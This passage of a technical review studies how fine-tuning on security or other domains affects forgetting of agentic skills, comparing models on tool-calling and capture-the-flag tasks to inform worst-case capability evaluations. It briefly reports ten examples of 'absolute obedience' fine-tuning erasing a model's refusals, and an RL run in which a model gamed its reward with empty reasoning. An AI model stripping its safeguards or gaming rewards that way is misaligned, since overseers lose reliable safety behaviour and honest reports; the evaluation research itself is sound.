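
KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) ÷ π(y|x)]

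where π₀ is the original model, π is the tuned one, and the sum runs over all possible responses y. Take a prompt to which the original responds with a tool call 90 percent of the time and with prose 10 percent of the time. If the tuned model splits evenly between the two, the divergence is 0.37. If it makes the tool call only 10 percent of the time, the divergence is 1.76. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The order of the models matters, and this version grows large when the tuned model rarely gives responses that the original gave often.

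Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with RL on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. The mathematics and chemistry examples for SFT came from stronger models. RL rewarded only success and did not penalize moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting on six other tests, including MMLU, IFEval and a coding test. SFT lowered those scores, while RL left them nearly unchanged. On chemistry and tool use, much of the drop under SFT came as the model approached its highest scores on the new task. This matters for worst-case estimates, because an evaluator seeking the highest score trains in that range.

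To find out why, the researchers studied a small image classifier that had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many labels were equally correct. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about pictures of clothing, and 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

RL tends to keep a model close to the original because it reinforces what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time, by method B 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. Rewarding success shifts it toward using A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. SFT might instead teach a method C that the model would almost never have tried. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a success-or-failure reward converges on the successful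 behavior nearest the original model's. The proof uses the divergence with the two models swapped. In the toy experiment, this version predicted forgetting almost as well as the unswapped one, explaining 93 percent of the variation.

Two further tests suggest that the source of the training data matters more than the algorithm. On the chemistry task, training a model only on its own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the classifier the correct labels closest to its original behavior, SFT forgot even less than RL did. They say they can't explain why a larger divergence disrupts old skills, so KL divergence may predict forgetting well without causing it.

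Divergence has also failed to predict forgetting reliably. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that more divergence went with more forgetting after training on news, but with less forgetting in three of four comparisons after training on biomedical documents. Each comparison had only six data points, so this is weak evidence. Training the model on its own rewrites of the documents did not reliably reduce forgetting either. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct kept its IFEval score of 85.3 after training on the original biomedical documents, but fell to 75.3 after training on its own rewrites. A rewrite is still based on someone else's text, so this is not a fair test of learning from a model's own attempts at a task.

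*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that also favors RL. In its model, SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behavior, while RL largely keeps it. But the RL target in that model explicitly includes the old behavior, so the result provides little evidence about RL that rewards only the new task.

Models trained with RL can also forget a lot. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles both images and text, on five tasks in a row. Its average on other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 percent with SFT and less sharply, to between 50.9 and 53.1 percent, with standard RL methods. They argue that what matters is divergence on the old tasks, and that divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the tasks are similar. A model could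 therefore answer virology questions almost as before but use a terminal very differently.

Training an agent in one environment can make it worse in another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of five simulated environments at a time and tested it in the other four. Four of the five agents improved on average in environments they had not trained in. But the agent trained in BabyAI, a simple grid world, fell from 28.6 to 10.3 in WebShop, an online shopping task. Because these are complete tasks with many turns, the drop is a loss of end-to-end performance, though outside the field of training. Xi and colleagues link this uneven transfer to differences in the knowledge each environment requires and the actions it allows.

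### Why small losses matter over many steps

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how much performance a model can lose on an old task:

loss ≤ B √(H × D ÷ 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, D is the average divergence per token on the old task, and H now stands for the maximum length of the response in tokens. If the response can be a hundred times longer, the divergence per token has to be a hundred times smaller for the same guarantee. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be far lower. Still, a change that is harmless in a one-line answer may reduce performance in a long terminal session.

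A simple example with invented numbers makes the effect clearer. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model performs each step correctly with probability r, and it also needs a fact that it knows with probability k. If a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of success is

k × rⁿ

With 30 steps and 98 percent reliability per step, the model gets through all the steps 54.5 percent of the time. If it knows the fact with probability 0.6, it succeeds 32.7 percent of the time. Now suppose domain training raises that probability to 0.8:

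| Model | Knows the fact | Reliability per step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 98% | 32.7% |
| Tuned, equally reliable | 80% | 98% | 43.6% |
| Tuned, less reliable | 80% | 95% | 17.2% |

In the last row, ΔK is +20 points and ΔE is −15.5 points. A fall in reliability to about 97.1 percent is enough to cancel the benefit of the added knowledge. The margin shrinks as tasks get longer. Reliability could fall to about 92.5 percent over 5 steps before the benefit disappeared, but only to about 97.7 percent over 100 steps. Ordinary tests could easily miss such changes. In a test of 200 single tool calls, a drop from 98 to 95 percent is six more errors, which might be chance.

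The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently of one another and of whether the model knows the fact. Real mistakes tend to cluster, which makes small losses in reliability less damaging than the formula suggests. In an extreme case, a model might make no mistakes in 95 percent of its runs and fail at every step in the rest. Its average reliability per step would be 95 percent, and it would complete 95 percent of its tasks rather than 21 percent.

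A more serious objection is that agents can notice and repair their errors. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, and the agent can try again. If both models repair 80 percent of their mistakes, the original succeeds 53.2 percent of the time and the less reliable tuned model 59.2 percent, so the tuned model's added knowledge outweighs its lower reliability. But repairing errors is also an agentic skill, and training could weaken it too. If the tuned model repairs only half of its mistakes, its success rate falls to 37.4 percent.

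Repeated attempts also help the tuned model. Suppose neither model can repair errors, but each gets ten independent tries at every task and can tell when it has succeeded, as it can when it captures a flag. A model that has the necessary fact needs only one run without errors, but extra tries don't help a model that lacks it. The original would then solve about 60 percent of the tasks and the less reliable tuned model about 73 percent. So even if lower reliability makes the tuned model worse than the original for an attacker who gets one chance, it can still be better for one who can keep trying.

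## Whether the lost skill is erased or only suppressed

A model that no longer calls tools after fine-tuning may have lost the ability, or it may just not be using it. Its test scores would be the same either way. The difference matters because anyone who has the weights can keep training the model. If an afternoon of training restores the skill, an attacker with the weights can easily get it back.

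Retraining can show whether fine-tuning has erased a skill or only suppressed it. If the skill is erased, the model must learn it again, so the amount of retraining needed should be proportional to what the model lost, and practice on one kind of task should do little for others. If the skill is only suppressed, it should return after very little retraining, even in cases the retraining did not cover. Palit and colleagues trace this distinction to psychology, which has long separated the information a person has stored from what they can access.

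### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

The clearest measured case is the one mentioned earlier, in which heavy training on formal proofs cut a model's tool-calling accuracy from 89.4 percent to nearly zero. The developers of that model, Goedel-Prover-V2, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung and colleagues tried to restore the lost skill. Formal mathematics is harmless, so the case is evidence about heavy specialization in general, not about any dangerous subject.

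The model did not get worse at proofs when it stopped using tools. ProofNet contains 186 undergraduate-level theorems, and a model's pass@32 is the share that it proves at least once in 32 attempts. Qwen3-32B scored 13.44 percent with a search tool, and the prover scored 21.51 percent without using the tool available to it, so ΔE was positive in the target field. But the prover also stopped using tools everywhere else, and it missed whatever it could have achieved with a tool.

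Chung and colleagues wanted to teach the prover to search Lean's theorem library before writing a proof, but neither the prover nor Qwen3-32B could produce good examples alone. Qwen3-32B searched competently, but only 0.46 percent of its proofs compiled. The prover wrote much better proofs but skipped the search. Chung and colleagues therefore ran Qwen3-32B's searches on a pool of roughly 250,000 problems, discarded its final proofs, and had the prover write new ones from the same search results. This raised the share that compiled to 21 percent. They kept the roughly 18,000 traces in which the proof compiled and used at least one retrieved theorem.

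Training the prover on 100 of these traces raised its accuracy on single-turn BFCL calls from 4.6 to 83.8 percent, although the traces contained only theorem searches and BFCL's functions deal with things like weather, databases and file systems. ProofNet pass@32 rose from 40 problems to 48, or 25.81 percent. Of those 48 proofs, 36 used a retrieved theorem that the prover had never named without search, so the tool supplied knowledge that the prover lacked. On the 244 easier competition problems of MiniF2F, 84 percent of which the prover already solved, the retrained model solved five fewer.

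Chung and colleagues tried a simpler approach, blending the weights of the prover and Qwen3-32B in steps of 10 percent, from all prover to all Qwen. As Qwen's share grew, the blended model called tools more often but proved fewer theorems, and no blend kept both skills. However, merging weights has reduced forgetting in some other settings.

### What the hundred examples brought back

The figure of 83.8 percent covers requests that a model can satisfy in a single turn. The other BFCL categories recovered much less (all scores are percentages):

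| Test | Qwen3-32B | Prover | +100 traces | +1,000 | +18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn calls | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Making no call when no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Basic multi-turn tasks | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Multi-turn tasks with long inputs | 33.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 6.5 |

After 100 traces, the model had regained 94 percent of its parent's accuracy on single-turn calls but only 28 percent on basic multi-turn tasks. Its scores on tests that require storing and retrieving notes stayed below 5 percent, where Qwen3-32B had scored between 16 and 37 percent. With 120,000 theorem-search traces, accuracy on basic multi-turn tasks fell to 2.0 percent.

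There is therefore good evidence that the ability to write a valid tool call was only suppressed, but weak evidence that the ability to carry out a long task was. This doesn't show that the prover's multi-turn skill was erased. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which training purely on multi-turn examples did not improve BFCL multi-turn scores. Since even training on the right kind of task can fail to help, theorem searches may be the wrong training material for reviving this skill.

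The retrained model also called tools when it shouldn't have. The prover had scored 95.8 percent on the tests where no tool fits, because it almost never called one. After training on 100 traces, the model made an unnecessary call in nearly four out of five cases. Every trace included a search, so the model had no examples of when not to call a tool. An agent that did this would waste steps and might act on irrelevant results.

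### How little training was it?

Chung and colleagues used only 100 examples, but they chose them carefully. They dropped traces with only trivial searches and favored those with varied queries, several tool calls and proofs that used more of the retrieved theorems. A run on 100 random traces would show how much this selection mattered.

The model also trained on each of the 100 examples 128 times, which makes 50 weight updates at 256 examples per update. Training on the set of 1,000 traces took about 125 updates, and training on the set of 18,000 took about 70. Chung and colleagues argue that relearning an erased skill should take more and more data, whereas here recovery leveled off at about 100 examples. But the three runs used broadly similar amounts of training, so they show that extra variety added little but can't show how recovery grows with the amount of training. Still, 50 updates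 is very little for a model that had trained on 1.8 million proofs.

Another reason for caution is that Qwen3-32B, the prover's own parent, wrote the tool-use part of every trace. Learning to imitate its parent was probably easier for the prover than learning to imitate an unrelated model. The test format was also closer to the traces than it might seem. Chung and colleagues emphasize that the traces used XML-style calls while BFCL uses JSON, but the calls in the traces were JSON objects between XML tags.

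They also point out that blends of the two models mentioned tools well before they could operate them, and take this as a sign that some awareness of tools had survived. But every blend contained weights from Qwen3-32B, so the awareness may have come from that model instead.

The prover had not lost every agentic skill, since it could still act on feedback, at least in one familiar format. Lin, Tang and colleagues trained it to read Lean's error messages and revise its proofs (*Goedel-Prover-V2*, 2025). Two rounds of revision raised the number of university competition problems it solved from 43 to 57.

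One result that doesn't depend on the traces hints that the skill was suppressed. The prover's overall accuracy on single-turn calls rose from 5.4 to 18.4 percent after a further stage of RL on Lean alone. That stage contained no general tool use, so it is very unlikely to have taught the skill. However, Lin and colleagues also averaged the model's weights with those of the base model after RL, which may have restored some of the base model's tool use.

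### Spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues use the term spurious forgetting for a drop in performance when the model still has the underlying knowledge. Their experiment with invented biographies, described earlier, has an advantage over the Goedel-Prover study because its facts are arbitrary, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model infer another's. If a model answers correctly about people who were absent from the retraining data, it must have kept those facts.

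When Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to about 96 percent. The experiment shows that the facts survived, but because the retraining covered 50,000 people, it doesn't show that a handful of examples could have recovered them.

In a second experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test, for a safety score of 100 percent. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent reduced the score to zero, and fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99 percent. This recovery doesn't prove that the refusals were only suppressed, because refusing is a simple habit that a capable model might learn from ten examples even if it had never had it before.

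Tool use raises the same difficulty. Unlike a list of birthdays, it has general rules that a model can learn from a few examples and apply elsewhere. Perhaps 100 good traces would teach any capable 32-billion-parameter model to call tools, so success on unfamiliar functions doesn't prove that the old skill survived.

### Comparison with a model that never had the skill

The obvious control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, then trained it to write them again. They gave the same retraining to a control model whose original data contained no twists. In one comparison, both models started retraining with twists in 12 percent of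 their stories. After 30 steps, the share was 56 percent for the model that had once written twists and 31 percent for the control, which caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, so the difference at 30 steps could be nine stories against five.

Jain and colleagues have stronger evidence from models trained to count letters. Fine-tuning made some of these models much worse at their original counting task, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. Deleting neurons can't teach a model to count, so the skill must still have been there. The same reasoning applies to the facts that Palit and colleagues restored by removing a single direction from each weight update.

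The most informative controls come from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models on ordinary games but left out the training signal for every reply to a check, so the models never directly learned to answer one. When they later restored the signal, the models acquired the skill with less than 1 percent of the training tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent counting a warm-up without any examples of the skill. A competent model can thus learn a related skill it never had with very little training, so quick recovery alone is weak evidence that a skill was only suppressed.

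Starting from the same level, however, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had lost it needed to relearn it. The advantage of having had the skill was much less consistent for grammatical agreement in web text, where the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7.

Marosi and Antal also resumed training without any examples of replying to check. Models that had lost the skill through training in reverse regained most of it within 12 steps. Their score for choosing legal escapes rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1, while the scores of models that had never had the skill moved by less than 0.03. A skill that returns without examples was almost certainly suppressed rather than erased. The method of removal may matter, though, because training in reverse is quite unlike fine-tuning on security reports.

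### How suppression can turn into erasure

A skill may also be suppressed first and erased later, as training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half. They could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and this ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it also decayed.

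Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the two stages to different movements of the weights. A steady push in one direction suppresses the behavior, while random noise in the updates slowly wears away what lies beneath it. With a learning rate of η, the distance a weight has moved after t steps is roughly

steady push: η × t

random noise: η × √t

The number of steps needed to reach a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady push and 1/η² under noise. Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and erosion nine times as fast. Experiments at three learning rates fit this prediction well. If large models behave the same way, an evaluator who trains hard to get the highest possible domain score risks permanent damage.

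The speed of relearning changed accordingly. Between suppression and erosion, the models relearned most of the missing rules much faster than an untrained model could learn them. After erosion, they relearned most of them more slowly than an untrained model. That comparison rests on a single run. Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of whether a skill has been erased, because relearning had begun to slow while the internal representations were still intact. Longer training had suppressed the behavior more strongly, so restoring it took more steps.

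Models trained on English and French text showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on English alone stopped them from writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but they recovered it at once if French text was added back soon enough. After longer training on English alone, they relearned French much more slowly. In code-writing models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Luo, Lee and colleagues saw the two stages only in some cases. The Goedel-Prover study did not vary the length of the proof training, so it can't show how close the prover came to losing tool use permanently.

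### A test for a hazardous domain

A convincing test in cybersecurity would need at least two models with the same domain training, one that had been a capable agent beforehand and one that had not. The second could start as a developer's pretrained release, from before any chat or tool training, although it may have learned some tool use from the web. The evaluator would train both models on the same small, randomly chosen set of traces from a harmless field and count the updates each needed to reach a given success rate on complete tasks of 30 steps or more. Repeating the test after short and long domain training would show any shift from suppression to erasure.

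A third model, trained to make tool calls in an incompatible format, would help rule out familiarity with the form of the task as the explanation for fast relearning. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) used a similar control for facts by first teaching some models a wrong answer to the same question. Those models showed no advantage in learning the right answer, so practice at answering the question could not explain why other models relearned the right answer quickly.

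If a model that lost its agentic skill relearns it in a tenth as many updates as a model that never had it, the skill was probably suppressed rather than erased. If both need about the same number, the quick recovery shows only that the skill is easy to teach.

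## Evidence from cybersecurity models

Few developers of security models measure both ΔK and ΔE. Some train a model on security knowledge and report many security scores and a few general ones, but only test it on tasks that take a single answer. Others train a model to act as an agent and test it on whole tasks, but don't measure what it knows.

### Models trained for knowledge

MiST provides the best evidence that a model can learn a good deal about security without losing general ability. Ovadia and colleagues tested two sizes. In the table, "Security" is the average of thirteen scores, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems (all scores are percentages):

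| Model | Security | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 90.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| MiST-8B | 61.7 | 88.5 | 74.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6 | 91.1 | 81.6 | 94.0 |
| MiST-32B | 63.2 | 90.9 | 82.1 | 93.5 |

Only the 32-billion-parameter pair is a true before-and-after comparison, because MiST-8B did not start from the chat model in the table. MiST-8B's 1.5-point deficit on IFEval could therefore come from weaker chat training, and part of its 13.1-point security gain could come from chat training too. MiST-32B's 0.2-point drop on IFEval is about one prompt out of 541.

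Nearly half of MiST-32B's total security gain came from two of the thirteen scores. It rose from 26.0 to 55.2 percent on a test of identifying attack techniques in a text, and from 6.3 to 28.3 percent on a test of choosing measures to reduce a risk. Familiarity with the catalogs of attacks and defenses in its training data probably helps on both tests. On PrimeVul, the test closest to hands-on work, a model gets credit only if it correctly judges both a vulnerable function and its repaired version. With step-by-step prompting, MiST-32B scored 15.0 percent, one point below its parent, though it beat its parent when it gave a plain yes or no. The model clearly learned more about security, but there is little sign that it got better at analyzing code.

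Ovadia and colleagues did not test tool use or long agentic work, and they switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. An attacker would presumably switch it on, so the scores leave out any damage that security training did to long reasoning.

In another experiment, Ovadia and colleagues gave MiST-8B and Qwen3-8B the same reinforcement learning on three security tasks with checkable answers, such as naming the type of weakness behind a vulnerability. MiST-8B was more accurate at every checkpoint and changed less during training, as measured by KL divergence. If smaller changes cause less forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, an attacker might cause less forgetting by further training a security model than a general one. But Ovadia and colleagues did not measure forgetting in this experiment, and all three tasks call for a single answer.

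Cisco checked Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning for losses more widely, on ten general tests, but against a less suitable baseline. To build the model, Cisco trained Llama 3.1-8B-Base on 8 billion tokens of security text, ran SFT on about two million examples with written-out reasoning, a little over a quarter of them about security, and finished with RL. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* compares the result with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model. Neither model was trained from the other, so this comparison has the same problem as the one for MiST-8B.

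On CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, the Cisco model scored 69.1 percent and its sibling 60.7 percent. On identifying the weakness behind a vulnerability, they scored 75.3 and 53.1 percent. But on two broader question sets, CyberMetric and SecBench, the Cisco model scored 0.8 and 2.4 points lower than its sibling.

The general scores were also mixed. The Cisco model was 10.9 points ahead on questions that require combining facts from several documents, 2.5 behind on IFEval and 4.6 behind on competition mathematics. The IFEval difference is within the reported margins of error, but the mathematics difference is well outside them. The security training may have lowered the mathematics score, or Meta may have trained its own model on more mathematics. None of the twenty benchmarks tests tool use or work over many steps.

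Cisco reports that the reward in the RL stage at first depended only on the final answer. The model learned to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, and might write just the word "No" where its reasoning should have been. Cisco fixed this by penalizing missing, very short or repetitive reasoning. Tests that measured only accuracy would have missed the problem, even though longer tasks probably depend on coherent reasoning.

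Llama-Primus-Merged, another security model based on Llama 3.1-8B in Cisco's comparison, fits the hypothesis better. It beat Meta's chat model by 13.4 points at identifying weaknesses, but scored 5.7 points lower on IFEval and 8.1 lower on competition mathematics. This is weak evidence that the model lost general skill as it gained security knowledge, because it scored no higher than Meta's model on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and Cisco didn't run it on any end-to-end task.

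DeepHat-V1-7B, a security model trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, did badly in the same comparison, partly because, unlike the other models, it often failed to put its answer on the last line as the prompt required. This failure is consistent with DeepHat's score of zero on multi-turn tool calls in the table by Vijay and colleagues. But neither comparison includes Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so we can't tell from them whether DeepHat lost the ability to follow a format or never had it.

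The evidence on RedSage, an 8-billion-parameter security model from 2026, is more limited. Ovadia and colleagues describe its training as continued pretraining on a large security corpus and SFT on conversations generated by AI agents. Training on such conversations is different from training a model to act as an agent. In their tests, RedSage averaged 56.5 percent on the thirteen security scores, compared with 48.6 for Qwen3-8B and 61.7 for MiST-8B. They did not run RedSage on their general tests, so their results cover its security knowledge but not any loss of general ability.

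### Why results from different papers do not line up

It would be convenient to take a security model's score from one paper and its parent's score from another. Two sets of results for Qwen3-8B show why this doesn't work. Ovadia and colleagues and Cisco tested the same model on three of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ovadia and colleagues | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 58.2 | 64.9 |
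| MMLU, computer security | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| SecEval | 66.7 | 88.6 |

The largest gap, 21.9 points on SecEval, is bigger than the average gain of either MiST model. Ovadia and colleagues turned thinking off, while Cisco ran Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model. The two teams also used different parts of SecEval, one with 2,189 questions and the other with 1,225. Comparing Cisco's SecEval score for Qwen3-8B with Ovadia and colleagues' score of 71.5 for MiST-8B would suggest that security training lowered the model's score by 17 points. In a single setup, MiST-8B scored about 5 points higher than Qwen3-8B.

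Benchmarks that developers build themselves are even harder to use. Two of Cisco's ten security tests are proprietary, so an outsider can't simply download them to add a missing parent model. The same goes for the ten tasks that an individual developer wrote to compare Qwen3-8B with its tuned copies. A score of 24 successes in 30 attempts on those tasks can't be compared with a Cybench score, because nobody has measured the relative difficulty of the two sets.

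Even public hacking exercises change between studies. Zhuo and colleagues found problems in 6 percent of the challenges in their three collections, repaired some and left out 17 that they could not set up. They also limited each attempt to 40 turns, whereas the earlier version of their test software capped spending at $3 per attempt. Switching from a spending limit to a turn limit would affect expensive and cheap models quite differently. Comparisons here are therefore worth much only when the same team ran both models in the same setup.

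### Agents tuned for software repair

Two studies took models specialized in a neighboring field and tested them on security work from start to finish. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collects 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent receives a project's source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. A program can check this.

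Wang and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models that other developers had fine-tuned to repair software: SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and OpenHands-LM. None solved more than 2.0 percent of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4, the best general model under the same conditions, solved 17.9 percent. The agent software can't have caused the low scores, because all three models had been tuned to work with it.

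These numbers don't show that repair training weakened anything. Wang and colleagues did not test the models that the three were tuned from, which might have scored just as badly. Claude Sonnet 4 is a far stronger model to begin with. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model, solved only about 2.5 percent, largely because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Reasoning settings also made a large difference. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning to 22.0 percent with extensive reasoning. All of these scores date from 2025, and current models are much more capable.

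Zhuo and colleagues found something similar with SWE-agent-LM, another family of models tuned for software repair. The 7-billion-parameter version captured no flags in their three CTF collections. Its attempts showed basic failures to follow instructions, which the researchers attribute to severe overfitting to repair work. The 32-billion-parameter version still followed instructions but solved 12.7 percent of the challenges, compared with 23.2 percent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

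Zhuo and colleagues call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the base model in this comparison, but elsewhere they state that SWE-agent-LM came from Qwen2.5-*Coder*-Instruct. The 10.5-point gap may therefore reflect differences between the two Qwen models as well as the effect of repair training. Still, repair training probably did damage the small version, which completely failed to follow instructions even though Alibaba had trained its base model to follow them.

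That damage seems to have been reversible. Zhuo and colleagues then trained both families on the same 9,464 records of agents solving security challenges. The small SWE-agent-LM rose from zero to 16.7 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 16.8 percent after the same training. This recovery is consistent with a skill that had been suppressed, but also with one that had been erased and taught again, since 9,464 long records are much more training than the hundred examples that restored tool calling in the theorem prover.

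### Training on security work itself

In their main experiment, Zhuo and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the exact model it was fine-tuned from. The training records came from two copies of DeepSeek-V3, one playing a capture-the-flag contestant and the other the computer terminal. The simulated contestant made mistakes, read error messages and changed its approach, sometimes with a small hint. The researchers kept only sessions that ended with the correct flag.

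ΔE was clearly positive on end-to-end cybersecurity tasks, where all three Qwen3 models improved by 9 to 11.4 points. Qwen3-32B went from solving 60 of 91 high-school challenges to 75, from 9 of 192 university challenges to 26, and from 2 of 40 professional challenges to 7.

Part of the improvement was in agentic skill rather than knowledge of hacking. Zhuo and colleagues counted an agent as stuck when it took the same action three times in a row. Fine-tuning reduced the share of stuck runs from 46.4 to 19.2 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 17.4 to 7.4 percent for Qwen3-32B. The tuned 8- and 14-billion-parameter models still outperformed the original models when each got up to five tries at a challenge.

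A side experiment in the same paper is more important for the hypothesis. Zhuo and colleagues also produced training records in a simpler way, by having a model write each whole session in one go instead of simulating the contestant and the terminal separately. These sessions were shorter and more direct, with few errors along the way. Training on them made the models much worse:

| Model | Training records | High-school challenges solved | Runs stuck in a loop |
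|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| | Written in one go | 25.3% | 73.5% |
| | Simulated step by step | 64.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 60.4% | 11.1% |
| | Written in one go | 34.1% | 54.9% |
| | Simulated step by step | 73.6% | 7.8% |

After ordinary SFT on security material, Qwen3-14B failed 24 of the 55 challenges it had previously solved. Scores also fell on the two harder collections, with Qwen3-8B dropping to zero on both. These results directly measure a negative ΔE, since the fine-tuned models were worse than their parents at completing security tasks from start to finish. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

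The smooth sessions probably taught the models to expect commands to work. A model that has rarely seen an error has few examples of what to do after one, so it is unsurprising if it repeats the last command. If so, the training weakened error correction, the skill that most affects the odds of completing a long task.

This is still not a complete case of the hypothesis, because Zhuo and colleagues did not test the models' knowledge. The sessions contained many facts about security, so ΔK may well have been positive. They also tested this method as a baseline for their better one. A careful evaluator would notice that the tuned model did worse than its parent and discard it, but one who runs only a knowledge test, or never tests the parent, is more likely to miss the decline.

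### Antares and the cost of always finding something

Antares offers the other clear comparison between security-tuned models and their parents. The task comes from *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), which uses 500 real vulnerabilities from 290 code repositories. The agent has at most 15 read-only commands to find the files that contain a given type of weakness.

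The score balances two things. Precision is the share of submitted files that are correct, and recall is the share of correct files that the agent submitted. The file F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a flaw involves three files and the agent submits two, one of them correct, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.4. An agent that submits nothing scores zero.

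IBM's Granite models, from which Antares was trained, scored between 0.000 and 0.001. The three Antares models scored 0.135, 0.209 and 0.223, and the best system, GPT-5.5, scored 0.229. The gain from training is real, but the Granite models could barely do the task beforehand, so they had almost no skill at it to lose.

Vijay and colleagues report that the SFT data for Antares was 71.5 percent reasoning about security, 13.1 percent research and general material, and only 15.4 percent records of agents searching through code. After this stage, before any RL, the largest model scored 0.198. A training set can evidently be mostly security knowledge and still produce a working agent, provided that it includes some agentic work. Vijay and colleagues did not train a version without the search records, so we don't know how much those records contributed.

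How the model learned from those records also mattered. Vijay and colleagues added a training objective that encouraged the model to represent similar kinds of terminal output in similar ways, so that two directory listings would have similar representations even if their file names differed. Without this objective, the smallest model scored 0.021 after SFT instead of 0.108. Both versions trained on the same data, so knowing a model's training data isn't enough to predict how good an agent it will be.

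The Antares models did poorly on the second half of the benchmark, in which the agent gets the same repository after the developers have repaired the flaw and should report nothing. They passed 0.8 to 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 100 percent for the Granite models, so they named at least one suspect file in nearly every repaired repository.

That collapse is weaker evidence of a lost skill than it looks. An agent also passes the second half if it runs out of commands without submitting anything, and Priyanshu and colleagues point out that Granite's high scores may reflect a failure to engage with the task. A parent model that never reports a flaw hasn't shown that it can recognize clean code. But being good at the first half doesn't make the collapse unavoidable. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting found flaws slightly better than Antares and passed the second half 27.9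 percent of the time. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, scored 0.186 on the first half and passed the second 58.2 percent of the time.

The training probably encouraged this. Every repository in the RL stage contained a vulnerability, and the reward discouraged the model from declaring too early that there was none. An attacker might tolerate the false alarms, since checking a suspect file takes only time. In a longer attack, though, an agent that can't tell when a lead is worthless would keep running commands to pursue it.

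The function-calling results may show a trace of the same problem. Antares-1B gained 23.9 points on BFCL's multi-turn tool calls and 22.5 points on single calls to real-world functions, but its overall score rose by only 1.6 points, from 24.69 to 26.26. Unless those two parts carry very little weight, the score on some other part must have fallen. Vijay and colleagues don't break down the rest, but the test also covers whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits. The theorem prover that relearned tool use from a hundred examples had trouble with this.

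### The missing comparison

Vijay and colleagues describe earlier security models, including Cisco's Foundation-Sec, as good at classification and structured reasoning but unable to navigate repositories or run terminal commands. This description is close to the hypothesis of a model that appears expert but performs poorly in practice. However, the 27 models that Priyanshu and colleagues ran on the repository tasks include none trained mainly for security knowledge. Both teams work at Cisco and share several members, so they presumably had access to Foundation-Sec. The only measurements supporting the description are the function-calling scores, which don't include the parent models for comparison.

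None of these studies compared a model trained on security knowledge with its exact parent on the same end-to-end security tasks. The direct comparisons all involve training on agentic work: the simulated hacking sessions, the repository searches, the individual developer's ten tasks and OpenAI's training of gpt-oss on capture-the-flag exercises. They show that such training can raise or lower ΔE, depending on the training method. They do not show how training on vulnerability reports and textbooks affects an agent, which is the case the hypothesis is mainly about.

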